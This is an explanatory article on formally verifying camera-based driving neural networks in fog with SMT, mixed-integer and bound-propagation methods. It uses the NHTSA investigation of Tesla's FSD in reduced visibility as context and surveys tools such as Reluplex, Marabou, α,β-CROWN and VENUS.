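# SMT verification of driving networks in fog and other low visibility

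## What a solver is asked about a car in fog

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) verification checks software by mathematical proof. It uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold together. In driving, engineers use this method to answer yes-or-no questions about a neural network that takes in camera images and helps control a car. Each answer holds for a whole range of images, including images no camera has recorded. An engineer writes the network as one set of constraints and the fog as another, adds a safety requirement such as a minimum amount of braking, and runs the solver to find out whether any fog in the stated range could make the network violate the requirement.

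### The Tesla investigation

Fog already causes trouble for cars that rely on cameras. On 18 March 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) stepped up an investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. NHTSA's memo opening the new stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury among them. FSD uses only cameras, without radar or lidar (ranging by laser), and the driver has to watch the road throughout.

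NHTSA alleges that Tesla's system fails to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", software meant to recognise when glare or something in the air has degraded the camera images and then alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software missed common conditions of this kind or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency does not allege that FSD recognised a hazard and then braked too little. Braking is still relevant, because in further crashes identified in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

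Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. Associated Press (2026) reported that, by Tesla's account, the new software would have prevented three of the nine crashes, but NHTSA wrote only that the update "may have affected" three, so its benefit is less certain than the press coverage suggests. NHTSA also suspects that crashes went unreported, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling kept the company from identifying them uniformly.

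The case has moved slowly. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, based on four crashes, and closed it on the day of the upgrade. The closing memo, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), still gives the older estimate of 2,410,002 vehicles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests. It defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear for itself (wipers deal with most rain, headlights with darkness) and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the road ahead. The requests include the greatest distance at which the system detects an object in each of clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and a description of any braking that the car starts when or before the system disengages. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request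 for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, moved the deadline for eight of the requests from 12 August to 23 September. The October timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) shows no recall, closure or other entry for this investigation after the March upgrade.

A solver checks only the behaviour of the network itself. Detection distances in fog come from measurements on a test track or from recorded drives.

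### From camera image to brake

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. An image enters it as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, and at the end the network outputs a few numbers. Training adjusts the weights over many example images until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The weights then stay fixed, so the same image always produces the same output. Nobody wrote the rule that the network follows, but it can be used in a proof because every number in it is available.

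A perception network outputs a description of the car's surroundings, such as where the lane runs, whether there is a pedestrian, and how far away the next vehicle is. A separate controller, usually a rule that engineers wrote by hand, computes the braking from the estimated distance and the car's speed. Suppose the rule is to brake whenever the gap is under 40 metres. If a vehicle stands 35 metres ahead in fog and the network's estimate is 55 metres, the car does not brake, even though the controller works exactly as its programmers intended.

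In the other arrangement, the network takes in the image and outputs the brake command itself, with no controller. The command might be a number between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking). Engineers call a network end-to-end when it covers every step from camera to driving decision. Tesla uses the term for its own system. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reported in November that the company had announced an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network". The term doesn't specify exactly what the network outputs. NHTSA describes FSD as projecting a path forward, which still has to be converted into brake pressure.

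The formula given to the solver depends on whether the design is end-to-end or has a separate controller. Let brake(x) denote the braking that results from camera image x. This is the network's output in an end-to-end design, but with a separate controller it is the result of running the network and then the controller, so the formula must include both. Alternatively, one can check only the perception network, requiring that its estimate never exceed the true distance by more than some margin. That requirement is easier to write down, but it takes a separate proof to show that the controller brakes hard enough when the estimate is too high by the full margin.

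### The query and its two answers

Given one road scene with a stopped car ahead, the solver is asked whether there is any fog strength in a stated range at which the self-driving car brakes less than it must.

Three ingredients turn this into mathematics. The fog strength, written ε, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far an image has moved from its clear version (0) towards its fully foggy one (1). The fog region R is the set of all the inputs in question: here one scene at every fog strength in the range, though R may take in many scenes. The threshold τ is the least acceptable brake output. The requirement, the minimum-braking property, is then

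for every x in R: brake(x) ≥ τ.

The solver does not receive the property in this form. It works rather like a student with a system of equations, looking for values of the unknowns that satisfy every line, and it has no way to go through infinitely many images one after another. But a claim about all images in R is false exactly when at least one image in R breaks it. So the engineer hands over the negation, a description of the failure:

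x is in R, and brake(x) < τ.

For a single clear image x₀ and fog strengths up to 0.6, this unfolds into a short list in which ε, x and y are the unknowns:

- 0 ≤ ε ≤ 0.6
- x = fog(x₀, ε)
- y = brake(x)
- y < τ

The second line stands for whatever formula adds the fog, and the third stands for the entire network. The third line causes nearly all the difficulty, because the solver has to treat the bend in each of the network's simple functions as a separate choice between two cases.

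If some assignment satisfies every line, the solver answers SAT, for satisfiable, and returns the assignment. This is a counterexample, a particular fog strength and image at which the car brakes too little. If no assignment satisfies every line, the solver answers UNSAT, which proves that no such counterexample exists. The names mislead newcomers because "satisfiable" sounds like good news, but the lines describe a failure, so SAT means that the failure can happen.

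In a hypothetical example, the brake output for a scene falls steadily as the fog thickens, y = 0.8 − 0.5ε, and τ is 0.45. Over fog strengths from 0 to 0.6, the output never drops below 0.5, so the answer is UNSAT. Extending the range to 0.8 for the same network changes the answer to SAT, because every fog strength above 0.7 gives an output below 0.45. The solver might return ε = 0.75 with y = 0.425.

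Queries of this form are common well beyond braking. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance on the University of York's website, describe several for a network that predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast. The standard query, local robustness, is whether any input within a small distance δ of a given one changes the prediction. A targeted query checks only for one particular error, such as labelling a fast driver as slow. The minimum-braking property is like a targeted query because it concerns errors in one direction only. It also differs from local robustness in the region of inputs it covers. Thick fog alters most pixels of an image, many of them by a lot, so a foggy image is much further than δ from its clear original, and a proof about tiny disturbances of the clear image does not cover it.

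The property sets only a lower limit on braking, so a network that brakes fully at every image passes for any τ, even though nobody could drive the car. An engineer who cares about needless braking has to write a second property, with an upper limit on brake(x) for scenes where the road is clear. One of NHTSA's requests covers both kinds of error, since it concerns the changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether they led to more missed detections.

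### Test, search, proof

The usual way to test a driving network is to run it on one or more images and compare each output with the threshold. A failure is conclusive, but a pass applies only to the image tested.

Fog strength is continuous, so a failure can lie between the values that testers choose. Suppose the brake output is 0.5 at almost every fog strength but drops to 0.4 in a V-shaped notch 0.008 wide, centered at 0.635. Networks built from piecewise-linear functions can produce this shape. With τ at 0.45, the output is too low between 0.633 and 0.637. Testing at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 takes 101 tests, and all of them pass. A hundred fog strengths drawn at random would miss the failure about two times in three.

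A falsifier is a program that searches for failures instead of checking a fixed list of tests. It may start from any input and repeatedly change it in the direction that lowers the brake output. This is fast, works on large networks and finds many failures that fixed tests miss. It would do badly in the example, because the output is flat on both sides of the notch and the slope there gives no direction to follow. A more serious limitation is that finding no failure doesn't prove that none exists, since the search may have started in the wrong place.

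A solver's UNSAT covers every fog strength in the range, including the notch, because it rests on an argument about the whole interval rather than on selected points. The solver's reliability matters more than a falsifier's because an UNSAT is harder to check than a counterexample. Anyone can quickly check a counterexample by feeding the image to the network and reading the brake output. An UNSAT comes with no image, so the user has to trust the solver or check a long chain of reasoning.

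A verifier, meaning any program that tries to prove such properties, is sound if the property holds whenever it reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Useful verifiers that are sound but incomplete compute a range that must contain the output but may be wider than necessary. If the true minimum over the region is 0.47 and the computed range runs from 0.41 to 0.8, a property with τ = 0.45 holds, but the verifier cannot confirm it. A complete verifier would settle the case, possibly after a very long time. In practice engineers set a time limit, and a run that reaches it neither proves nor disproves the property.

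Grese and Pasareanu note that engineers can also amplify counterexamples and retrain the network on them to make it more robust. Engineers must then run the solver again to check whether the retrained network has the property.

### What the proof covers

A proof of this kind covers only the region that somebody specified. If R contains one scene at fog strengths from 0 to 0.6, then UNSAT gives no information about fog strength 0.61, or about the same road with a lorry on it instead of a car. It also gives none about sun glare or airborne dust, which are part of the Tesla investigation along with fog and would each need their own region. R contains only fog generated by the formula, so an image of real fog that looks different lies outside R, however thin the fog is. The proof also applies only to the network as specified. If the car's computer runs a version with rounded weights, it computes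 a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

Grese and Pasareanu likewise caution that robustness proofs hold only for small regions around individual points. One remedy they describe is to group similar data points with the same label into clusters and verify a larger region around each cluster's centre. They also suggest keeping the verified regions in the deployed system as guards, so that software can check during operation whether the current input lies inside one. This is hard to do for fog because one scene at all fog strengths forms a thin curve in the space of possible images, and a picture from a moving car will practically never fall exactly on it.

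The minimum-braking property has another limit, which would remain even if R contained every foggy image. It is an open-loop property, so it covers only the network's output on given inputs, not the car's motion. A closed-loop property is a claim about how the car moves when that output controls it, for instance that it stops before the obstacle from any starting distance between 30 and 60 metres, whatever the fog strength. Braking changes the car's speed and therefore its next position, where the camera records a new image and the network produces a new brake output. Proving a closed-loop property requires constraints for the car's dynamics and for how the image changes with distance, in addition to those for the network and the fog.

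Neither kind of claim implies the other. A car may brake at τ on a verified image, but a tenth of a second later its camera may produce an image outside R, which the proof does not cover. τ may also be too low to stop the car in time, in which case the car can satisfy the property at every moment and still collide. Conversely, if the network's output dips below the threshold for one frame in fifty, the car may still stop with room to spare.

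NHTSA's complaint about Tesla involves both kinds of question. Whether the degradation detector responds to a given foggy image is an open-loop question. If the detector is itself a network, a solver could check this in the form above, with an alert score in place of the brake output. Whether the driver gets the alert in time to respond depends on the speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead, how the fog thickened over the preceding seconds, and the driver.

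## How a network became a set of constraints, from 2017

In the braking query, the line y = brake(x) stands for the entire network. An SMT solver can't use that line until someone writes it out in a form the solver accepts, here linear equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or". A short program can do this one neuron at a time.

### One equation and one choice per neuron

A neuron first takes the weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and adds a constant, the bias. Call the result z:

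z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Since the weights and the bias are fixed, this is a linear equation in the unknowns z, x₁, x₂ and so on. The neuron then applies its activation function to z. The usual choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0. If a is the neuron's output, the solver receives

(z ≥ 0 and a = z) or (z ≤ 0 and a = 0).

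The ReLU is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Each case contains only linear constraints, so the "or" between them is the only part that a method for linear problems can't handle.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a tiny network as an example, with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. The query is whether any input from 0 to 1 gives an output of at least 0.5:

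- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
- z₁ = x and z₂ = −x
- a₁ = max(0, z₁) and a₂ = max(0, z₂), each written as two cases
- y = a₁ + a₂
- 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1

A network that reads camera images has the same parts, but far more of them. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, list the kinds of layer that can be written as linear constraints and choices between cases. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image, and each output is a weighted sum, so the layer gives one linear equation per neuron. The shortcut connections in residual networks are linear too. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers, becomes a choice with one case per number. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid have no straight pieces, so linear constraints can only approximate them.

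### Why the cases multiply

Choosing a case for every ReLU leaves a linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities that computers can solve quickly even when the list is long. But the number of possible combinations doubles with each ReLU, so a network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ of them, and one with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Only undecided ReLUs count towards n, meaning those that could be active for one input in the region and inactive for another. In the tiny network, x is never negative, so one combination is enough, with the first ReLU always active and the second always inactive (at x = 0, both cases give the same output).

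Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. For problems of this class a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The proof turns a well-known problem of the class, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to make every clause true by choosing true or false for each letter. Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not r" is 1 − r. A clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ then needs a single ReLU:

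1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

Each clause's output is 1 if at least one of its three terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. The final neuron adds up the clause outputs, and the query requires the sum to equal the number of clauses. Any input that meets this requirement solves the puzzle, so a fast method for all network queries would also be a fast method for all 3-SAT puzzles.

The original NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues had gaps. Inputs are real numbers, so the network must exclude values between 0 and 1, but the extra neurons they give for this purpose also allow x = 0.5. This is easy to fix, because max(0, x − ½) + max(0, ½ − x) is the distance from x to ½, and requiring that distance to be ½ leaves only 0 and 1. The other half of the proof, that a solution is quick to check, needs a limit on the length of the numbers in that solution. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest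 Neural Networks* (2021) explains why guessing real numbers does not work without such a limit, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies it. The 2021 paper also strengthens the result by showing that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with just one layer.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict how long verification will take for a particular network and road scene. That time can be anywhere from a second to impractically long.

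### A grid of images, searched with Z3

Two groups presented solver-based methods at the same conference in 2017. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) replaced the infinitely many images around a given one with a finite grid. The user picks an image, a region around it in which a person would give every image the same label, and a set of small changes called manipulations. Their program, DLV, applies the manipulations one after another until the grid covers the region, and checks whether the network's label ever changes, using the general-purpose SMT solver Z3 for the search. They mention weather conditions as something a manipulation could represent, but in their experiments they raised and lowered individual numbers inside the network by fixed steps.

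A grid can miss a failure that lies between its points, like the narrow notch in the braking example. Huang and colleagues reply that digital images are themselves a grid, because each pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so a search in steps of one unit skips no possible image. They are right, but they concede that such a search is impractical. DLV therefore starts with coarser steps and carries the region forward through the network, choosing finer steps in each layer.

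A small experiment shows why the refinement matters. The network had two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and it classified points as above or below a curve. The researchers drew a square with sides of length 2 around one point and placed nine grid points in it. All nine got the same label, although parts of the square belonged to the other class, so a "safe" verdict from this grid would have been wrong. DLV found a point where the label changed when it used a new grid in the first hidden layer. The guarantee against such errors assumes that no finer grid would reveal another label, which the researchers say they can't confirm for large networks.

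They ran DLV on a laptop, and the image classifiers it handled were large for the time:

- For a network with 600,810 weights that reads handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), DLV took up to several minutes to find a wrongly labelled image.
- For a network with about 1.25 million weights that sorts small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), it took between a few seconds and 20 minutes.
- On German traffic signs, it turned a stop sign into a speed limit of 30 in about 20 minutes, and a speed limit of 80 into one of 30 within seconds.
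- For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, it found a street sign that became a "bird house" after 6,346 changes in the second layer. It reported another street sign safe.

The last verdict of "safe" covers only changes to the numbers DLV had altered, which were at most 20,000 of the 3.2 million in that layer, or about 0.6 per cent. The method was good at finding failures in big networks, but its proofs covered only small parts of the region.

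### Reluplex postpones the choice

Katz and colleagues kept the region continuous and changed the solver. They started from the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every unknown. When a value is outside its permitted range, the algorithm moves it back and adjusts others to keep the equations true. If no adjustment can help, the constraints have no solution.

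Reluplex ("ReLU with simplex") applies the same treatment to ReLUs. It stores z and a as separate unknowns and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU. In the tiny network, every value starts at 0. The output y must be at least 0.5, so the solver raises it to 0.5, and the equation y = a₁ + a₂ then requires a₁ = 0.5. This breaks the first ReLU because z₁ is still 0, so the solver raises z₁ to 0.5 as well. That makes x = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5, which is consistent with a₂ = 0. Every constraint now holds, so the answer is SAT with x = 0.5, and the solver never had to choose whether a ReLU was active or inactive.

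Sometimes a ReLU constraint fails again after each repair. After five repairs of the same ReLU, Reluplex makes a case split. It assumes that the ReLU is active and solves the rest, then tries the inactive case if that fails. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the assumption that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits is responsible, the solver can drop the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

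The test used 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Together they took up less than 3 megabytes and replaced a 2-gigabyte lookup table. Each network had 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers but only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scored five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

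On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex found all the answers, in 2 to 93 seconds each. The general-purpose SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 found none, and Yices and MathSat found two each. Proofs of more realistic requirements took much longer, as these results from Katz and colleagues show:

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
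| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder far away: advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining. 35 of 36 networks violated another requirement, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, which meant the requirement was wrong.

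Each group criticised the other's method. Katz and colleagues pointed out that an UNSAT result from a grid holds only if the grid represents the continuous region correctly. Huang and colleagues doubted that Reluplex would scale, since it had handled 300 ReLUs and their own digit classifier contained 630,016. They were right about scale, and most later work has gone into handling larger networks. Treating the space as continuous, whose benefit they also questioned, does help with fog because fog strength is continuous.

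Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but the Reluplex paper states that this does not guarantee soundness.

### Whole-number switches

Mixed-integer programming is the main alternative to case splits inside an SMT solver. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Suppose z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. Tjeng and colleagues add a switch d, which must be 0 or 1, and replace the "or" with four inequalities: a ≥ z, a ≥ 0, a ≤ u·d and a ≤ z − l(1 − d). Setting d = 1 forces a = z, and d = 0 forces a = 0. The solver first allows d to take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easy linear program, and then tries 0 and 1 separately where it has to.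 For finding the smallest change that alters a label, their program was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, and it handled networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. Much of the speed depends on how tight l and u are. For one digit classifier, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 58 seconds when they calculated l and u for all possible images instead of the small region around the given one. Katz and colleagues had also tried a mixed-integer solver, Gurobi, which finished three of the eight simple queries. They had given it one very large constant in place of l and u, so their comparison probably made the approach look weaker than it is.

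### Bounds on every neuron

The numbers l and u come from bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, a range that each neuron cannot leave. The simplest version uses plain intervals. If x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 2 and 3, then x₁ − x₂ lies between −3 and −1. This is cheap even for a very large network, but the ranges quickly become too wide. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1:

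- z₁ = x and z₂ = x + 2
- a₁ = max(0, z₁) and a₂ = max(0, z₂)
- y = a₁ − ½a₂ + 1

Since z₂ lies between 1 and 3, the second ReLU is always active, and a₂ = x + 2 can replace its two cases. The first ReLU could be active or inactive. With a₁ between 0 and 1 and a₂ between 1 and 3, interval arithmetic puts y between −0.5 and 1.5, but y actually stays between 0 and 0.5. To reach −0.5, a₁ would have to be 0 while a₂ is 3, but a₂ is 3 only at x = 1, where a₁ is 1. The interval bounds are too wide because they are computed as if a₁ and a₂ were independent, when both depend on x.

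A method called CROWN preserves much of that connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For an undecided ReLU with limits l and u, the lines are

s·z ≤ a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where s can be any slope from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower one runs through the bend. In the example, substituting a₂ = x + 2 turns the output into y = a₁ − ½x. The upper line gives a₁ ≤ ½(x + 1), so y ≤ ½. The lower line with s = ½ gives a₁ ≥ ½x, so y ≥ 0. Both bounds are exact here, though in a deep network the lines leave some slack at each undecided ReLU and the slack adds up. The slope also matters. With s = 0, the lower bound on y would be −0.5, no better than the intervals. A later version, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes (the α in its name) to make the bound as tight as it can.

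To prove a minimum-braking property this way, the verifier computes a linear lower bound on brake(x) − τ over the whole region. The minimum of this bound over a box of inputs is easy to compute, because it occurs where every input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and every input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit. If the minimum is above 0, the property holds, however loose the bound is. Otherwise, the property may or may not hold.

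Branch and bound handles the cases that the first bounds leave unresolved. The verifier cuts an unresolved region into smaller boxes, computes new bounds for each, discards the boxes it has proved and cuts the rest again (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). Smaller boxes give tighter lines. In the example with s = 0, one cut at x = 0 is enough, because the first ReLU is inactive in the left half and active in the right, and y ≥ 0 follows in both. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of boxes at once, which Li and colleagues give as a main reason the method scales better than SMT or mixed-integer solvers.

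A verifier can also branch on a ReLU, as in a case split. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks, because there are finitely many ReLUs, and once each has a fixed case, a linear program finds the true minimum output. A verifier that only cuts the input region may never finish if the lowest output in the region exactly equals the threshold.

### Fixing ReLUs before splitting them

Every ReLU that the bounds settle halves the number of combinations left, so all of these solvers now compute bounds first. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is active throughout the region, and a = z replaces the "or". If u is at most 0, the ReLU is inactive, and a = 0 replaces it. Tjeng and colleagues start with intervals and run a slower, tighter calculation only for the ReLUs still undecided. This cut their average preparation time per image from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds without weakening the result. Reluplex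 also tightens its bounds during the search, and Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about 10 per cent of the ReLUs before the bounds settled the rest.

Marabou, which succeeded Reluplex in 2019, began as a reimplementation with its own simplex engine and only limited reasoning about the network as a whole. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that runs a CROWN-style analysis with the latest bounds each time the search reaches a new state, and passes any tighter bounds back to the search. DeepSoI, which has replaced the Reluplex procedure as the default, adds up how badly the current values violate all the ReLUs and tries to reduce that total to 0. If it has to split, it picks the ReLU with the largest effect on the total. Users can also hand the whole problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program, since the better solver depends on the query.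 The Reluplex line continues in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks.

Marabou 2.0 can also back an UNSAT result with a proof that a separate checker can verify. The proof records the search as a tree of case splits and gives, for each branch, a combination of the constraints that contradicts the bounds. In 2024, proof production did not yet work with some of Marabou's features, including parallel solving.

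The bounds can settle fewer ReLUs when the region is wider. Katz and colleagues checked local robustness around five points on one ACAS Xu network. For one of these points, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01, about 22 minutes at 0.05 and four hours at 0.1. A region that includes thick fog is wide. If the solver receives only a separate range for each pixel, the region also includes images in which one half of the road is clear and the other half has vanished. No fog would produce such images, but they leave many ReLUs undecided.

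The fog formula removes those images if it is added to the query as constraints, with fog strength ε as the only free input. The verifier can then bound each neuron with linear functions of ε and split the fog range into short intervals. Marabou 2.0 has a parallel mode that splits input ranges this way, but by default it does so only for queries with at most ten inputs. A query about one scene under varying fog is within that limit because it has one free input, even though the camera image has thousands of pixel values.

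## How to say "a foggy road" in mathematics: four proposals, 2018 to 2021

A fog formula has to start from a photograph, so each proof covers only one scene. An engineer would rather prove the minimum-braking property for every image of a foggy road with a stopped car ahead. To do that, the engineer would have to define all of those images for the solver as constraints on pixel values, and nobody knows how to write those constraints.

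The problem did not come up with ACAS Xu, the aircraft system in the Reluplex tests, because each of its five inputs has a meaning. "Intruder straight ahead" is a range for one of the angles. A single pixel has no such meaning, since a brightness of 0.4 could belong to a car, a shadow or a wet road. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS* that the task is also circular. A formula that located the pedestrians in any image without error would already be a pedestrian detector, and the car could use it in place of the network.

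Leaving the images undescribed does not work either. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, report that if every pixel may take any value from 0 to 1, verification always produces counterexamples. Experts reject these counterexamples, which include images without any texture, because they are so far from anything seen in practice.

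### Why a ball of small pixel changes does not help

Most early proofs about images were of local robustness, so their region was a ball containing every image whose pixels are all within δ of their values in a given photograph. Foggy images lie outside a small ball, and a ball large enough to contain them also contains images in which nothing is visible. Suppose fog lightens a dark car from 0.1 to 0.6 and the road behind it from 0.4 to 0.7. The car is still darker than the road, so a driver could see it. A ball that contains this image needs δ of at least 0.5, and every ball that large also contains the plain grey image in which all pixels equal 0.5.

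A second photograph shows an empty road, where the car should not brake. The ball of the same size around it contains the same grey image. No network could have the required properties for both photographs, because it would have to both brake and not brake for the grey image.

In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) compare two altered copies of a handwritten digit. The brightened copy was at a distance of 17.16 from the original, and the copy covered in random noise was at 16.02. Any ball around the original that contains the brightened copy therefore also contains the noisy one, whose correct label is much less clear.

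### Brightness and contrast as unknowns

Kouvaros and Lomuscio replaced the ball with a formula. Each pixel x of a fixed photograph becomes

μx + ν,

where μ changes the contrast and ν the brightness. Because x is a known number, the result is linear in the two unknowns μ and ν, and a mixed-integer solver can use it as it stands. The formula goes in front of the network like an extra layer. The query then has two free inputs instead of one for each pixel, and a counterexample is a particular contrast and brightness at which the network changes its label.

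Their tool, VENUS, checked 100 handwritten digits that a small network of 1,481 neurons had labelled correctly. With μ between 0.99 and 1.01 and ν between 0.01 and 0.03, it settled all 100 in about a second each, but proved only two robust. With μ between 0.5 and 1.5 and ν between 0.1 and 0.7, it settled 97 and proved none robust. The method is complete, so the settled cases it did not prove robust are real failures of the network. Because nearly every answer was a counterexample, the experiment shows little about how long proofs take.

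As written, the formula can also produce impossible pixels. A pixel at 0.9 with μ = 1.2 and ν = 0.1 becomes 1.18, which is brighter than white. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, cut the values off at 0 and 1, using two ReLUs per pixel. If v is the new value, then

max(0, v) − max(0, v − 1)

equals v whenever v is between 0 and 1. It gives 0 for anything lower and 1 for anything higher, so 1.18 becomes 1.18 − 0.18 = 1. They built similar layers for hue, saturation and lightness, and a more complicated one for rotation. Existing bound-propagation tools can then treat the layer and the classifier as one network.

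Mohapatra and colleagues also measured how much is lost by giving each pixel its own separate range. For each of 200 test images, they looked for the largest change in lightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), that they could prove harmless. The table shows averages for one CIFAR-10 network and one trained on German traffic signs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Proved, with a separate range for each pixel | 0.00043 | 0.0025 |
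| Proved, with the lightness layer | 0.047 | 0.134 |
| Proved, with the layer and the range split into parts | 0.244 | 0.332 |
| Failure found by searching a grid of values | 0.263 | 0.365 |

The layer alone extended the proofs about 110-fold for CIFAR-10 and 54-fold for the signs. With splitting, the proofs came within 10 per cent of the point where the search found a failure, so they could not have extended much further.

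Rotation was harder to handle than brightness. When a verifier of this kind proves something about a set of images in one pass, the proof also covers every blend of those images. The average of a dim copy and a bright copy of a photograph is another copy of the same photograph, as long as no pixel reaches the cut-off, but the average of two rotated copies is a double exposure that may look like something else entirely. The verifier therefore has to split the angles finely enough that blends stay close to real rotations, which at first meant about 40,000 parts. Mohapatra and colleagues made this practical by sharing most of the calculation between parts. A fog formula that moves each pixel along a straight line towards its foggy value avoids the problem, as brightness does.

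With only one unknown, a solver is sometimes unnecessary. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, used the fact, already noted by Huang and colleagues, that digital images form a grid. Many slightly different rotations give exactly the same image after rounding, so their program, VeriVis, runs the network once for each distinct image. For a 299 × 299 image rotated by up to 2 degrees either way, at most 95,496 angles cover every case. The size of the network hardly matters, and Pei and colleagues tested 15 vision systems, including four driving models. On average, they could verify the required property for 31.7 per cent of the images.

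Mohapatra and colleagues object that a failure may lie between two neighbouring angles, but this applies only if the network receives unrounded numbers. If a photograph has 60,000 pixel values, and each moves in one direction through at most 255 steps as the fog thickens, there are at most about 15 million distinct images between clear and fully foggy. A computer can run a small network on all of them, so enumeration is a serious alternative for one scene and one fog strength. It becomes impractical when several settings vary together, because the numbers of cases multiply.

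Both the solver and the enumeration need a formula that approximates how weather changes an image. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, an effect that brightness and contrast adjustments can't reproduce because they change every pixel by the same rule. DeepCert, a tool from 2021, uses a formula for haze instead.

### A classifier for the condition

Cheng and colleagues worked on a network developed by Audi that takes in a camera image and outputs the car's next waypoint and the direction the car should face there. This approach is called direct perception because the network skips the usual step of identifying objects and lane markings. They wanted to prove, for example, that the network never steers far to the left when the road bends to the right.

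They defined "bends to the right" by example. People label images as showing such a bend or not, and a small classifier learns to reproduce the labels. Its inputs are the values of neurons in one of the last layers of the driving network, not the pixels. The solver then looks for values in that layer that meet two conditions:

- The classifier answers "bends to the right".
- The remaining layers of the driving network steer far to the left.

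The query leaves out the image and all earlier layers, which makes it small enough for an exact solver even if the full network has millions of neurons. An UNSAT answer covers every image that the classifier flags, because any image produces some set of values in the chosen layer. A SAT answer is less useful, since the values the solver returns may not correspond to any image.

The solver also needs limits on those values. Bounds calculated from all possible pixel values are too loose, so Cheng and colleagues took the limits from the training data, which came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway in varying weather. If a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6 in the data, the query limits the neuron to that range. These ranges still allowed too many unrealistic combinations, so in some cases the researchers also recorded how far the values of neighbouring neurons differed. New images may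 produce values outside the recorded ranges, so the car needs a monitor, a program that warns when this happens.

With these limits, they proved that the network never steers far left when the road bends right. They could not prove the more useful property that it never steers straight ahead on such a road, and they suspected a weakness in the network itself.

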